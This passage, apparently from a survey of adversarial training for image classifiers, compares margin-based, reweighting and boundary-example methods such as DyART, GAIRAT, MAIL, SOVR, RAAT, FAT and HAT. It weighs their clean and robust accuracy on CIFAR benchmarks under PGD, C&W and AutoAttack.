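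TRADES has higher robust accuracy than this setting of DyART at the larger radii of 12/255 and 16/255, but other DyART settings beat TRADES there, so the ranking depends on DyART's tuning. Xu and colleagues also report that DyART is more robust than existing defences on Tiny-ImageNet.

The extra weight on small margins, which gives DyART its name, seems to matter little. Xu and colleagues found that removing it, by setting α to 0, did as well at 8/255. The formula suggests this is because the weight on an image falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 just below γ at the standard settings (α = 3 and γ = 16/255). DyART therefore treats all margins under γ almost equally, and in practice it differs from other methods in its cut-off at γ and the way it computes the gradient.

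### DyART with generated images

With the same architecture and 10 million generated images added to the training data, DyART reached 63.89% robust accuracy and 93.69% clean accuracy. The clean accuracy is only about one point below that of the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench.

Two later entries with this architecture used 20 million generated images and norm-ball training. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reaches 67.31% robust and 92.44% clean accuracy, and *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* reaches 67.73% and 92.16%. DyART's robust accuracy is between three and four points lower than theirs, and its clean accuracy is 1.3 to 1.5 points higher. An older entry, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used 100 million images and reaches 63.38% and 87.50%, both lower than DyART's.

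The number and quality of the generated images differ across these comparisons, so none of them isolates the effect of the training method. In these comparisons, DyART is competitive and is among the methods that most favour clean accuracy over robustness. The leaderboard's top entry matches DyART's clean accuracy with almost ten points more robustness, but it uses a much larger network and far more generated images.

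### An independent test

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, took DyART apart to find out which pieces matter. They started from a simpler margin loss that Elsayed and colleagues proposed in 2018 and added DyART's components to it. The simpler loss skips the boundary search. It estimates the margin by treating the network as linear around the unperturbed image:

$$R \approx \frac{z^y(x) - z^{y'}(x)}{\|\nabla_x z^y(x) - \nabla_x z^{y'}(x)\|_q}.$$

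Training treats the denominator as a constant to save computation. All the networks were VGG-16, an older and smaller design, trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images and tested with perturbations of up to 8/255. For each method, the table shows the run with the highest accuracy under APGD on the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
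| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear margin estimate | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Same, with burn-in | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 25 | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 1000 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| Boundary search instead of linear estimate | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Boundary search with soft boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

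Only DyART has meaningful robustness. The variant that scores best under a single attack, at 49.3%, has almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART's advantage comes from its more accurate margin gradient, since a more accurate margin did not help without a more accurate gradient.

The linear classifier makes their suspicion plausible. With the denominator held constant, the margin of (1, 1) appears to have the gradient (0.2, 0.2), while the true gradient is (0.032, −0.024). Training on the wrong gradient raises both weights, which mostly inflates the score rather than moving the boundary. Croce and Hein found that inflated scores make cross-entropy attacks stall. That would explain why these networks look robust to one attack but fail under AutoAttack, though Brooks and colleagues did not check the size of the scores.

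Their conclusion that penalising small margins more heavily is very beneficial is less convincing. The exponential penalty brought no gain at λ = 25. Robustness jumped to 49.3% only at λ = 1000, which gives the whole margin term 40 times the weight, and they did not try the original penalty at that weight. At DyART's α of 3, the two penalties push on correctly classified images with nearly the same strength. The gain was also measured against a single attack, and it disappeared under AutoAttack.

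DyART's results in this test are mixed. Its robustness is real, since AutoAttack lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points more than the single attack does. But its clean accuracy is 16 points below that of ordinary training, a much bigger drop than on the larger network with generated data. The result also depends heavily on ordinary settings such as the learning rate. The DyART run with the best clean accuracy, 84.9%, had 18.8% accuracy under the single attack and 0.01% under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues did not run standard adversarial training or TRADES on VGG-16, so their study does not show whether DyART beats them there.

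### The price of finding the boundary

Both methods rely on finding the closest boundary point, which nobody can do with certainty. The derivation of the margin gradient assumes that $\hat{x}$ is this point. If the search returns a point that is only locally closest, the formula gives the gradient of the distance to that part of the boundary, and training can push that part away while a nearer part does not move. If the search stops at a point that is not locally closest, step 2 of the derivation fails and the formula is only approximate.

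PGD training has a similar problem, since its search may miss the highest loss in the ball, but it still trains on a hard point at the intended radius. A boundary method that searches poorly also gets the distance wrong, so it may treat an image as having already reached the target and stop training on its perturbed version.

Searching for the nearest boundary point more accurately takes more compute. MMA's line search adds only forward passes after PGD, so it takes little compute but is limited to the direction PGD chose. DyART's search computes a gradient at every step and usually improves with more steps. The soft boundary makes this practical when there are many classes. DyART depends most on careful tuning, but Brooks and colleagues found that it took so much compute that, in their first round of tuning, they gave each setting only three passes through the data with its loss. They also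 chose VGG-16 over the networks in the original papers to stay within their budget.

### Margins without a search

Some classifiers don't need a search for the nearest boundary point, because their structure gives a formula for the margin or a lower bound on it. A *nearest prototype classifier* stores a few representative points for each class and gives an input the label of the closest one. Suppose the closest prototype of the correct class is at distance 3 and the closest of any other class is at distance 5. Moving the input by $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the label cannot change until $r$ reaches half the difference, which is 1. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) builds on this property. It cites earlier work in which such classifiers had considerable robustness without adversarial training, and in which the perturbations that fooled them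 looked like blends with the other class.

A similar bound applies to any network with a known *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how much the logit margin can change per unit of distance. If the correct class leads by $q$, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than $q/L$ can change the answer. The linear classifier has $q = 7$ and $L = 5$, so the bound is 1.4, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. For deep networks the bound is usually much smaller than that distance. Training can raise the bound by increasing the lead while holding $L$ down. Scaling up the scores doesn't raise it, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies $L$ by ten. Ding and colleagues objected in 2018 that a limit strict enough to hold everywhere often harms accuracy, and that such methods had not yet achieved strong robustness.

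*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the same bound to detect adversarial examples. A perturbation of size ε changes the lead by at most $L\varepsilon$, so a wrong class can end up ahead by no more than $L\varepsilon - q$. Adversarial examples must therefore have small leads, which a detector can look for. Larger margins on unperturbed images reduce those leads further, so training that enlarges margins also helps the detector catch successful attacks.

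## Should samples near the boundary be perturbed more or less?

Current evidence suggests that samples near the boundary should be perturbed somewhat less, though the benefit is small. Several methods concentrate adversarial training on the images closest to the decision boundary. They do well against PGD, but under AutoAttack most are less robust than ordinary adversarial training, in one comparison by 16 percentage points. Giving the closest images smaller perturbations does not seem to reduce robustness and can raise clean accuracy. The most recent method that uses this idea improves on ordinary adversarial training by about one point, and much of that gain may come from another component of the method.

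### More weight or a smaller radius

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation radius and loss weight for every image. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) keeps the radius fixed but gives near-boundary samples more weight. Its motivation is the network's limited capacity. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two common image classifiers, easily fit all the unperturbed CIFAR-10 training images, but after 100 epochs of adversarial training they are still far from fitting the perturbed ones. As training goes on, more images withstand the attack. These mostly reinforce what the network already does, so GAIRAT shifts weight to the minority that still fail.

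GAIRAT argues that the loss cannot pick out the important images by itself, even though it is largest on the hardest examples. It attributes this to a "blocking effect", in which adversarial training teaches the network to avoid large losses, so the size of the loss no longer separates important images from unimportant ones.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) changes the radius instead. In its example, a picture of a bird closely resembles a picture of a deer. A full-sized ball around the bird would reach into the deer class, so the bird gets a small radius, while a deer far from any other class gets a large one. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) explains that after each epoch, an image's radius grows by a constant factor if the attack failed and shrinks by a constant factor if it succeeded. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware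 Perturbation Budget* (2024) replaces this search with a fixed formula that, like the earlier method, gives the largest perturbations to the images that are hardest to attack.

Smaller radii are mainly meant to protect clean accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) treats changing the training radius as a way to trade clean accuracy against robustness. In its experiments, training at 1.1 or 1.2 times the usual radius of 8/255 improved robustness only marginally.

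Which approach is right depends on why an image lies near the learned boundary. Suppose the boundary is 2/255 from a picture of a cat. If people would still see a cat at 10/255, the network is wrong everywhere in between, and training with a perturbation of 2/255 leaves most of the error uncorrected. But if people would also change their answer at 2/255, an image perturbed by 8/255 has the wrong label, and giving it extra weight makes the damage worse. All of these methods measure closeness to the learned boundary, which is the same in both cases, so they cannot distinguish the two.

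Weight and radius are also separate settings, so a method can raise one while lowering the other. This makes MMA training, from the previous section, hard to classify. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, group it with GAIRAT because it adapts the loss to each image. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, put it in the opposite group because it gives small perturbations to images with small margins.

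### Measuring closeness

GAIRAT measures closeness by κ, the PGD step count described in the first section. With at most $K$ steps, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

For $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight of almost 1. An image that is first misclassified after five attack steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that is still classified correctly after all ten has a weight of about 0.00005. The largest weight is about 22,000 times the smallest. A larger $\lambda$ makes the weights more equal.

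The paper approximates the distance to the boundary as κ, the number of PGD steps needed to cross it, times the step size. This approximation cannot be right for large κ. With a step size of 2/255, PGD reaches the edge of a ball of radius 8/255 in four steps. If an image is first misclassified on the ninth step, the formula puts the boundary 18/255 away, even though the attack crossed it within 8/255. Beyond four steps, κ reflects the length of the search more than the distance to the boundary.

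Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, found that the number of steps needed to fool the network also depends on the attack's path. On one image, standard PGD stopped making progress around step 14 and had not fooled the network after 50 steps, so GAIRAT would have counted the image among the safest. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the network on step 15.

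Their replacement, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), uses the network's output probabilities. With $p_k$ for the probability of class $k$, it computes

$$PM = p_y - \max_{k \ne y} p_k, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\gamma\,(PM - \beta)\big)}.$$

The measure is continuous and has the same value for any two attacks that end at the same point. MAIL usually applies it to the perturbed image, so the value still depends on where the attack ends.

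Neither this quantity nor the logit margin is a distance in input space, but for reweighting it may be enough to rank images correctly. Rescaling every score leaves the order of the logit margins unchanged, but that order can be wrong when scores change faster around some images than around others. An image with a logit margin of 4 that falls by 8 per unit of distance is about 0.5 from the boundary, while an image with a logit margin of 2 that falls by 2 per unit is about 1 away. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a network *margin-consistent* if the logit margin and the true margin rank all inputs identically. It measures how close a network comes to this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Logit margins are therefore a reasonable substitute for true margins on some networks but not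 on others.

### GAIRAT under stronger attacks

In its original results, GAIRAT raised the accuracy of a larger network, WideResNet-32-10, from 51.96% to 57.81% under 20-step PGD and from 51.28% to 55.61% under a 200-step version with restarts. Clean accuracy fell by about one point.

Within months, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reported that much of the gain was not real. The evaluation used Croce and Hein's rescaling trick, multiplying all the network's scores by ten while computing the attack. Rescaling lowered the final GAIRAT model's accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89% under 20-step PGD and from 50.32% to 43.27% under the version with restarts. For ordinary adversarial training, the same rescaling made the attacks weaker, so its lowest accuracy remained 46.08%. Running PGD for longer did not expose the problem, since even 200 very small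 steps had little effect on GAIRAT's accuracy.

The report attributes the fall to *gradient masking*, in which the gradients mislead an attack although the boundary is no farther away. A small calculation suggests how rescaling the scores helps the attack. A cross-entropy attack combines directions towards each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. Suppose the correct class scores 1, the closest wrong class 0.8 and the eight other classes 0. The closest wrong class gets only 22% of the weight, so most of the weight goes to classes the attack is unlikely to reach. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the closest wrong class's share to 99.7%.

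C&W, which works on score differences, goes after the closest rival directly. It also defeats GAIRAT. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared these methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, applying MAIL both to ordinary adversarial training and to TRADES:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.9% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
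| GAIRAT | 83.2% | 54.8% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| MAIL | 84.5% | 55.3% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 52.7% | 52.3% | 48.1% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.8% | 53.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, found an even larger gap under AutoAttack, with 48.6% for ordinary adversarial training and 32.6% for GAIRAT.

The GAIRAT paper responds in its conclusion, conceding that the method "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". It argues that nobody should expect training against one attack to protect against every other, and suggests adding more attacks to the training.

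That reply does not explain why the drop is so large. Ordinary adversarial training also uses only PGD examples, yet in Gao and colleagues' tests its accuracy was less than 3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while GAIRAT's was almost 24 points lower. When they trained GAIRAT on C&W examples and tested it with C&W, the drop remained.

### What happened to the easy images

Gao and colleagues found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images weights below 0.2, so training largely ignored them. The ignored images were not safe from attacks in general, since the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD differed considerably from the 10,000 most vulnerable to C&W. Gao and colleagues' own method, LRAT, moves weight only between an image and its perturbed versions, so no image drops out. LRAT repaired the damage done by GAIRAT but brought no gain over ordinary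 adversarial training, scoring 48.60% under AutoAttack compared with 48.57%.

Kanai and colleagues looked at the logit margins of the perturbed training images. After ordinary adversarial training, the margins formed two groups, with hard images near zero and easy images well above it. After GAIRAT, MAIL or MMA, the margins formed a single narrow peak near zero. These methods had lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the hard ones.

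They explain this with a simplified model in which training moves one image's scores directly, starting from zero. With $K$ classes, weight $w$ and a long training time $t$, cross-entropy produces a lead of roughly

$$\log(Kwt).$$

Multiplying an image's weight by ten therefore adds only log 10, or 2.3, to its lead, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the lead grows. The same effect makes very small weights harmful, since dividing an easy image's weight by 22,000 eventually lowers its lead by about 10. This model is only a guide, because all images share the same parameters in a real network, but it fits the observed margins.

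Kanai and colleagues also compared leads with the steepness of the scores. By that measure, most of the reweighting methods still had more images at risk than ordinary adversarial training did.

Their alternative, SOVR, leaves the easy images with ordinary cross-entropy and changes the loss for the hardest ones, 40% of each batch in the main CIFAR-10 setting. The new loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

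$$-z_y + \sum_k \log(1 + e^{z_k}).$$

In the simplified model, the lead then grows like 2 log($wt$), about twice as fast. The results below are averages of three runs on a variant of ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 81.6% | 48.0% |
| MMA | 85.5% | 37.2% |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 39.6% |
| TRADES | 82.5% | 48.8% |
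| SOVR | 81.9% | 49.4% |

MMA and GAIRAT have almost the same robustness, but MMA's clean accuracy is 7 points higher. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, MMA has higher clean accuracy but lower robustness, while GAIRAT is lower on both. SOVR's gain of 1.4 points over ordinary adversarial training is well outside the run-to-run variation of 0.2 to 0.3. So paying more attention to hard images can help if the easy ones are not neglected. Using the new loss on every image worked less well because it increased overfitting.

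The settings of MAIL support the same conclusion. For ordinary adversarial training, it uses γ = 10 and β = −0.5. This gives a perturbed image exactly on the boundary a weight of 0.007, compared with 0.993 for one that the network gets wrong with full confidence. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to images that the network misclassifies after the attack. The version for TRADES uses γ = 2 and β = 0, so its largest weight is only about seven times its smallest, and it leaves the loss on unperturbed images unweighted. This is the version that beat its baseline, by 2.5 points on ResNet-18. On a WideResNet-32-10 the gain was 0.5 points, which is close to the variation between runs.

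### Cutting perturbations near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested whether near-boundary samples need full perturbations. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a radius of 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They defined *boundary samples* as correctly classified images that an attack could cause the model to misclassify within 0.8/255, a tenth of the training radius. In some runs they reduced the perturbations of these images to 0.8/255 or zero. In other runs they did the same to the other correctly classified images.

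Changing the perturbations of the boundary samples had almost no effect on robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was better with a small perturbation. Reducing the perturbations of the other images severely damaged robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that full perturbations near the boundary make the boundary more complicated without making the network more robust.

The two groups probably differ greatly in size, so the contrast between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were equal. The PGD-trained network in Ding and colleagues' comparison lost 17.4 points of accuracy between radius 0 and radius 4/255. If those losses were spread evenly over that range, only about 3.5% of images would have margins below 0.8/255. Removing the perturbations from any 3.5% of the training images might do little harm. A fairer comparison would remove them from an equally small random sample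 of the other images.

The experiment also covers only a small part of the group that GAIRAT emphasises. GAIRAT gives high weights to images that are misclassified within the first few PGD steps, and their margins can be several times 0.8/255. So the result is good evidence that the images closest to the boundary do not need full perturbations, but it does not show how to treat an image with a margin of, say, 4/255.

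### RAAT

In *Robust Alignment Adversarial Training* (RAAT), Wang, Ye and colleagues use smaller perturbations and train the network so that its internal response changes in proportion to the perturbation, as long as its final answer stays the same. Halfway along a perturbation, the response should have changed half as much as it does at the end. Ordinary adversarial training instead pushes the network to treat an image and its perturbed version as the same.

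For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Attack the image within 0.8/255.
2. If the network still answers correctly, train on a full perturbation of up to 8/255. If not, train on the small one.
3. Make two randomly cropped and flipped versions of the image, $\dot{x}$ and $\ddot{x}$, and attack each at the full radius to get $\dot{x}'$ and $\ddot{x}'$.
4. If the network classifies the original image correctly, add a penalty when its prediction on a blend of the two attacked versions differs from the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked ones.

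With $f$ for the predicted probabilities and β for a random number between 0 and 1, the penalty in step 4 pushes towards

$$f\big(\beta \dot{x}' + (1-\beta)\ddot{x}'\big) = \beta f(\dot{x}) + (1-\beta) f(\ddot{x}).$$

Step 2 gives the small perturbation to boundary samples and to images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, because both fail the test in step 1.

The closest baseline is Cons-AT, an earlier method that keeps full perturbations for every image and adds a simpler consistency penalty. The penalty encourages similar predictions on two attacked versions of the same image. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the variation over three runs.

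| Training | Clean accuracy | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.92 ± 0.23% | 48.51 ± 0.16% | 46.74 ± 0.37% |
| TRADES | 79.67 ± 0.34% | 49.33 ± 0.13% | 47.62 ± 0.17% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 ± 0.21% | 49.37 ± 0.25% | 47.72 ± 0.22% |
| RAAT | 83.69 ± 0.27% | 51.07 ± 0.12% | 47.94 ± 0.25% |

RAAT improves on ordinary adversarial training by 0.77 points in clean accuracy and 1.20 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. If the ± figures are standard deviations, both gains are several times what chance would produce. Its gains over Cons-AT are only 0.27 and 0.22 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Cons-AT achieves most of the improvement without using smaller perturbations.

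The lead over Cons-AT is also much larger under C&W (1.7 points) than under AutoAttack. Part of the apparent gain disappears under the stronger attack, as it did for GAIRAT and MMA, though the loss here is far smaller.

Results in other settings are somewhat more favourable to RAAT. Wang, Ye and colleagues compared it with Cons-AT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10. RAAT had higher AutoAttack accuracy in all six cases, by 0.07 to 0.93 points, so its advantage in robustness is probably real. Its clean accuracy was higher in three cases, equal in one and lower in two, by 0.80 and 0.95 points. Its clearest advantage was on CIFAR-10 with the larger network, where it beat Cons-AT by 0.64 points in clean accuracy and 0.93 under AutoAttack.

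The appendix tests smaller perturbations and the consistency penalty separately on CIFAR-10. Each raised both clean accuracy and robustness, but the results appear only in a chart, without exact numbers. The robustness gain from smaller perturbations is somewhat at odds with the first experiment, which found that they made almost no difference to robustness. Adding only smaller perturbations to Cons-AT would isolate their contribution.

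### Images that still fail after training

Many methods for hard images assume that the network has not learned them well enough. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) disputes this, and *Robust Alignment*, which Wang and Liu also co-wrote, develops the same line of thought. In the first paper, they measured how far a perturbation moves a network's scores, using the mean squared difference between the scores before and after. They compared images whose labels the perturbation flipped with images that kept the right label.

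The experiments used three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, random noise moved the scores of the flipped images more than those of the others, as expected. Training on randomly perturbed images made this difference smaller, and adversarial training with PGD reversed it, so that the scores of the flipped images moved less.

Wang and Liu infer that adversarial training has trained the network too thoroughly on these images. Its scores barely change under the perturbation, but the boundary is still too close to the images. In their view, training for even more stable scores removes the information needed to move the boundary away and makes the boundary more complicated.

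Their measurement could have an explanation other than over-learning. An image with a small lead can flip after a small change because the perturbation only has to remove that lead. If one image leads by 1 and loses 2, while another leads by 10 and loses 5, only the first flips, although the second image's scores moved more. Kanai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have a large group of images with leads near zero. Dividing each change by the image's original lead would help separate this effect from over-learning.

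The finding does support Wang and Liu's narrower point that stable scores are not enough. It also gives a reason to doubt that weighting the usual loss more heavily will fix the failing images, which is consistent with what happened to GAIRAT.

Their method, *Robust Perception Adversarial Training* (RPAT), penalises the model when its scores do not change in proportion to the perturbation between the original image and the attacked one. It does not change any image's radius. Its practical benefit looks small. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *Robust Alignment*, RPAT has 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ReBAT, a 2023 method, has 82.09% and 50.72%. Adding RAAT's two components to ReBAT's code gives 82.76% and 51.65%, but the comparison does not include run-to-run variation.

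## Does adding examples near the boundary raise clean accuracy?

Training on examples made near the boundary raises clean accuracy compared with ordinary adversarial training. In the best-tested case, on CIFAR-100, adding these examples raised clean accuracy by almost five percentage points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about half a point. Some papers report much larger benefits from other methods, but their evidence comes from weak attacks.

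The methods in this section change which perturbed points the network learns from, whereas those in the previous section give each image its own weight or radius. PGD training uses the worst point it can find in the ball. These methods either replace that point with a milder one or train on other points as well.

### What clean accuracy normally costs

Any defence can gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness, so the amount it gives up matters. TRADES has a setting, β, that controls how much weight training gives to stable predictions. In the CIFAR-10 figures that Zhang and colleagues quote, lowering β from 6 to 1 raises clean accuracy from 84.92% to 88.64% and lowers accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.61% to 49.14%. This is a loss of about two points of robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained, and a new method is only useful if it loses less for the same gain.

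### Stopping the attack at the first error

Zhang and colleagues' early-stopped PGD, described in the first section, is the core of their method, *Friendly Adversarial Training* (FAT). Instead of the highest loss in the ball, FAT looks for the lowest loss among the points that the network gets wrong by at least some amount ρ:

$$\min_{\tilde{x} \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(\tilde{x}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\tilde{x}, y) - \min_{y'} L(\tilde{x}, y') \ge \rho.$$

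In practice, FAT replaces ρ with τ, the number of extra attack steps taken after the first error. If the attack never causes an error, FAT trains on the attack's final point, as PGD training would.

A one-dimensional example shows the conflict that FAT is meant to reduce. A cat is at position 0, a dog is at 3, the radius is 2 and the current boundary is at 1.5. A full attack moves the cat to 2 and the dog to 1. The model is then trained to output "cat" at 2 and "dog" at 1, which no single boundary can do while also classifying the original points correctly. If both attacks stop just after crossing the boundary, at 1.6 and 1.4, the labels still conflict, but only over a strip 0.2 wide.

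Real CIFAR-10 images of different classes are nearly seven times the usual radius apart, so their balls do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict may not appear among the images and look for it inside the network. They trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and projected the outputs of its seventh layer onto a plane. Examples from 20 steps of PGD mixed heavily with those of the other class, while examples from attacks that stopped at the first error did not. This difference is partly due to how the attacks work, since an example that has just crossed the boundary is unlikely to be deep among the other class.

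They also prove that the milder loss is still a valid target, because its average, added to the loss on unperturbed images, is an upper bound on the share of vulnerable images. This holds if the loss is at least 1 wherever the network is wrong, since even the mildest error in a ball then gives that image a loss of at least 1. The bound is tighter than the one from the worst losses, but a tighter bound need not produce a more robust network.

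The table shows their main CIFAR-10 results. The first three rows use WideResNet-32-10 and the others WideResNet-34-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT, radius 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT, radius 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| TRADES with early stopping, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
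| TRADES with early stopping, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At 8/255, early stopping raises clean accuracy by about two points in both cases and lowers robustness by at most 0.6 points, a far better trade-off than lowering β. However, the baseline figures come from earlier papers, so some of the gain may be due to other differences in training. FAT also compares less favourably with TRADES at β = 1, which has 0.7 points less clean accuracy than FAT at 8/255 but 3 points more robustness under PGD.

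The gain from the larger radius depends on the attack. FAT at 16/255 beats ordinary adversarial training by 4.1 points under PGD and by 1.9 under C&W. For TRADES, a gain of 0.5 points under PGD disappears under C&W.

These attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, which the main tests do not include. One reassuring sign is that FAT does not fall well below ordinary adversarial training when the attack changes from PGD to C&W, whereas GAIRAT, the reweighting method from the previous section, does.

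In tests on a small network and a ResNet-18, increasing τ, the number of attack steps taken past the boundary, lowered clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off at around τ = 2, so further steps mostly lowered clean accuracy. Stopping early also reduces computation, especially at the start of training, when most attacks succeed within a few steps.

FAT also kept working on CIFAR-10 at radii above about 15/255, where PGD training basically failed, although the version with τ = 3 began to decline above 23/255. But a radius of 16/255 is a much weaker requirement in FAT than in PGD training, because FAT uses larger perturbations only on images that withstand smaller ones. If a perturbation of 3/255 is enough to make the model misclassify an image, FAT perturbs the image by roughly that much even when the radius is 16/255. MMA training similarly perturbs each image about as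 far as the decision boundary.

### Keeping the worst example too

Robust overfitting is the fall in robust accuracy on test data as adversarial training continues. Methods that counter it reduce clean accuracy more than ordinary adversarial training does. In a 2022 workshop paper, Hameed and Buesser try to recover this accuracy by training on the first example that crosses the decision boundary as well as the worst one. PGD already passes through the first example on its way to the worst, so adding it requires only one extra forward pass.

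Temporal ensembling trains a network partly towards an average of its own earlier predictions. When first-crossing examples were added to this training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.11% to 83.99%, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed near 50%.

Other methods reach almost the same result without boundary examples. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of published methods, ordinary adversarial training reaches 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack when the final network averages the weights from many points in training. A version that also learns from other networks' softened predictions reaches 84.06% and 49.82%. On CIFAR-10, adding boundary examples is one of several ways to gain a point or two.

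The CIFAR-100 result is stronger. The starting method perturbs the network's weights during training, with emphasis on small-loss examples. Adding first-crossing examples raised clean accuracy from 57.65% to 62.50% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.14% to 26.57%. This is a loss of about 0.12 points of robustness per point of clean accuracy gained, compared with 2 points when lowering β in TRADES. The two averaging methods above reach only about 57% clean accuracy and 26% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, so they do not explain this gain.

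The result was weaker on SVHN, the house-number dataset, so the size of the benefit depends on the dataset, and the best figure is not necessarily typical.

### Helper points outside the ball

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary unnecessarily far away in certain adversarial directions, which hurts accuracy. Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT) builds on this finding. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same excess margin and uses a teacher network to limit it.

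HAT limits the margin with extra examples that lie farther out than the attack. If PGD moves an image $x$ to $x'$, the helper point is

$$x_{\text{helper}} = x + 2(x' - x),$$

which doubles the perturbation. As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) explains, HAT adds a term for these points to the TRADES loss, using a second network that has trained only on unperturbed images. Such a network is easy to fool, so the label it supplies is usually not the original one.

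Suppose a cat is at position 0, the radius is 1, and the nearest dog in the training data is at 10. Adversarial training teaches the model to answer "cat" up to position 1, but the boundary could still settle at 5. Adding a helper point at 2 with the label "dog" forces the boundary to lie between 1 and 2. The cat is still robust at radius 1, and the model now correctly labels any unperturbed dogs between 2 and 5.

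Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli themselves describe the helper examples as "wrongly labelled". For a radius of 8/255, the helper points can be up to 16/255 from the image, a distance at which only some perturbations change how people label it. When people would still give the original label, HAT teaches the network an error just outside the ball. One would expect its robust accuracy to fall faster than that of TRADES beyond 8/255, which a test at 8/255 alone would not show.

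In their code release, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli list results for a ResNet-18 trained without extra data: 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 93.08% and 52.83% on SVHN. Both CIFAR-10 figures are about two points above Wang and colleagues' results for ordinary adversarial training with the same architecture. The robustness gain is uncertain, though, because that baseline's AutoAttack scores vary by more than three points between papers.

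On CIFAR-100, HAT raises clean accuracy but loses some robustness. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with those of Hameed and Buesser, and adds two summaries of each pair of accuracies. The harmonic mean is twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum, and gives more weight to the lower one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
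| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.56% | 25.02% | 40.8 | 34.7 |
| TRADES | 55.39% | 24.51% | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| HAT | 59.19% | 23.75% | 41.5 | 33.9 |
| RAAT | 58.53% | 25.65% | 42.1 | 35.7 |
| Weight perturbation | 57.65% | 27.14% | 42.4 | 36.9 |
| Weight perturbation with first-crossing examples | 62.50% | 26.57% | 44.5 | 37.3 |

HAT beats ordinary adversarial training on the mean but not on the harmonic mean. Wang and colleagues use only the mean in the comparison that includes HAT, and report both measures in another comparison. The first-crossing examples improve both measures. The rows come from different papers, so the safest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the added examples.

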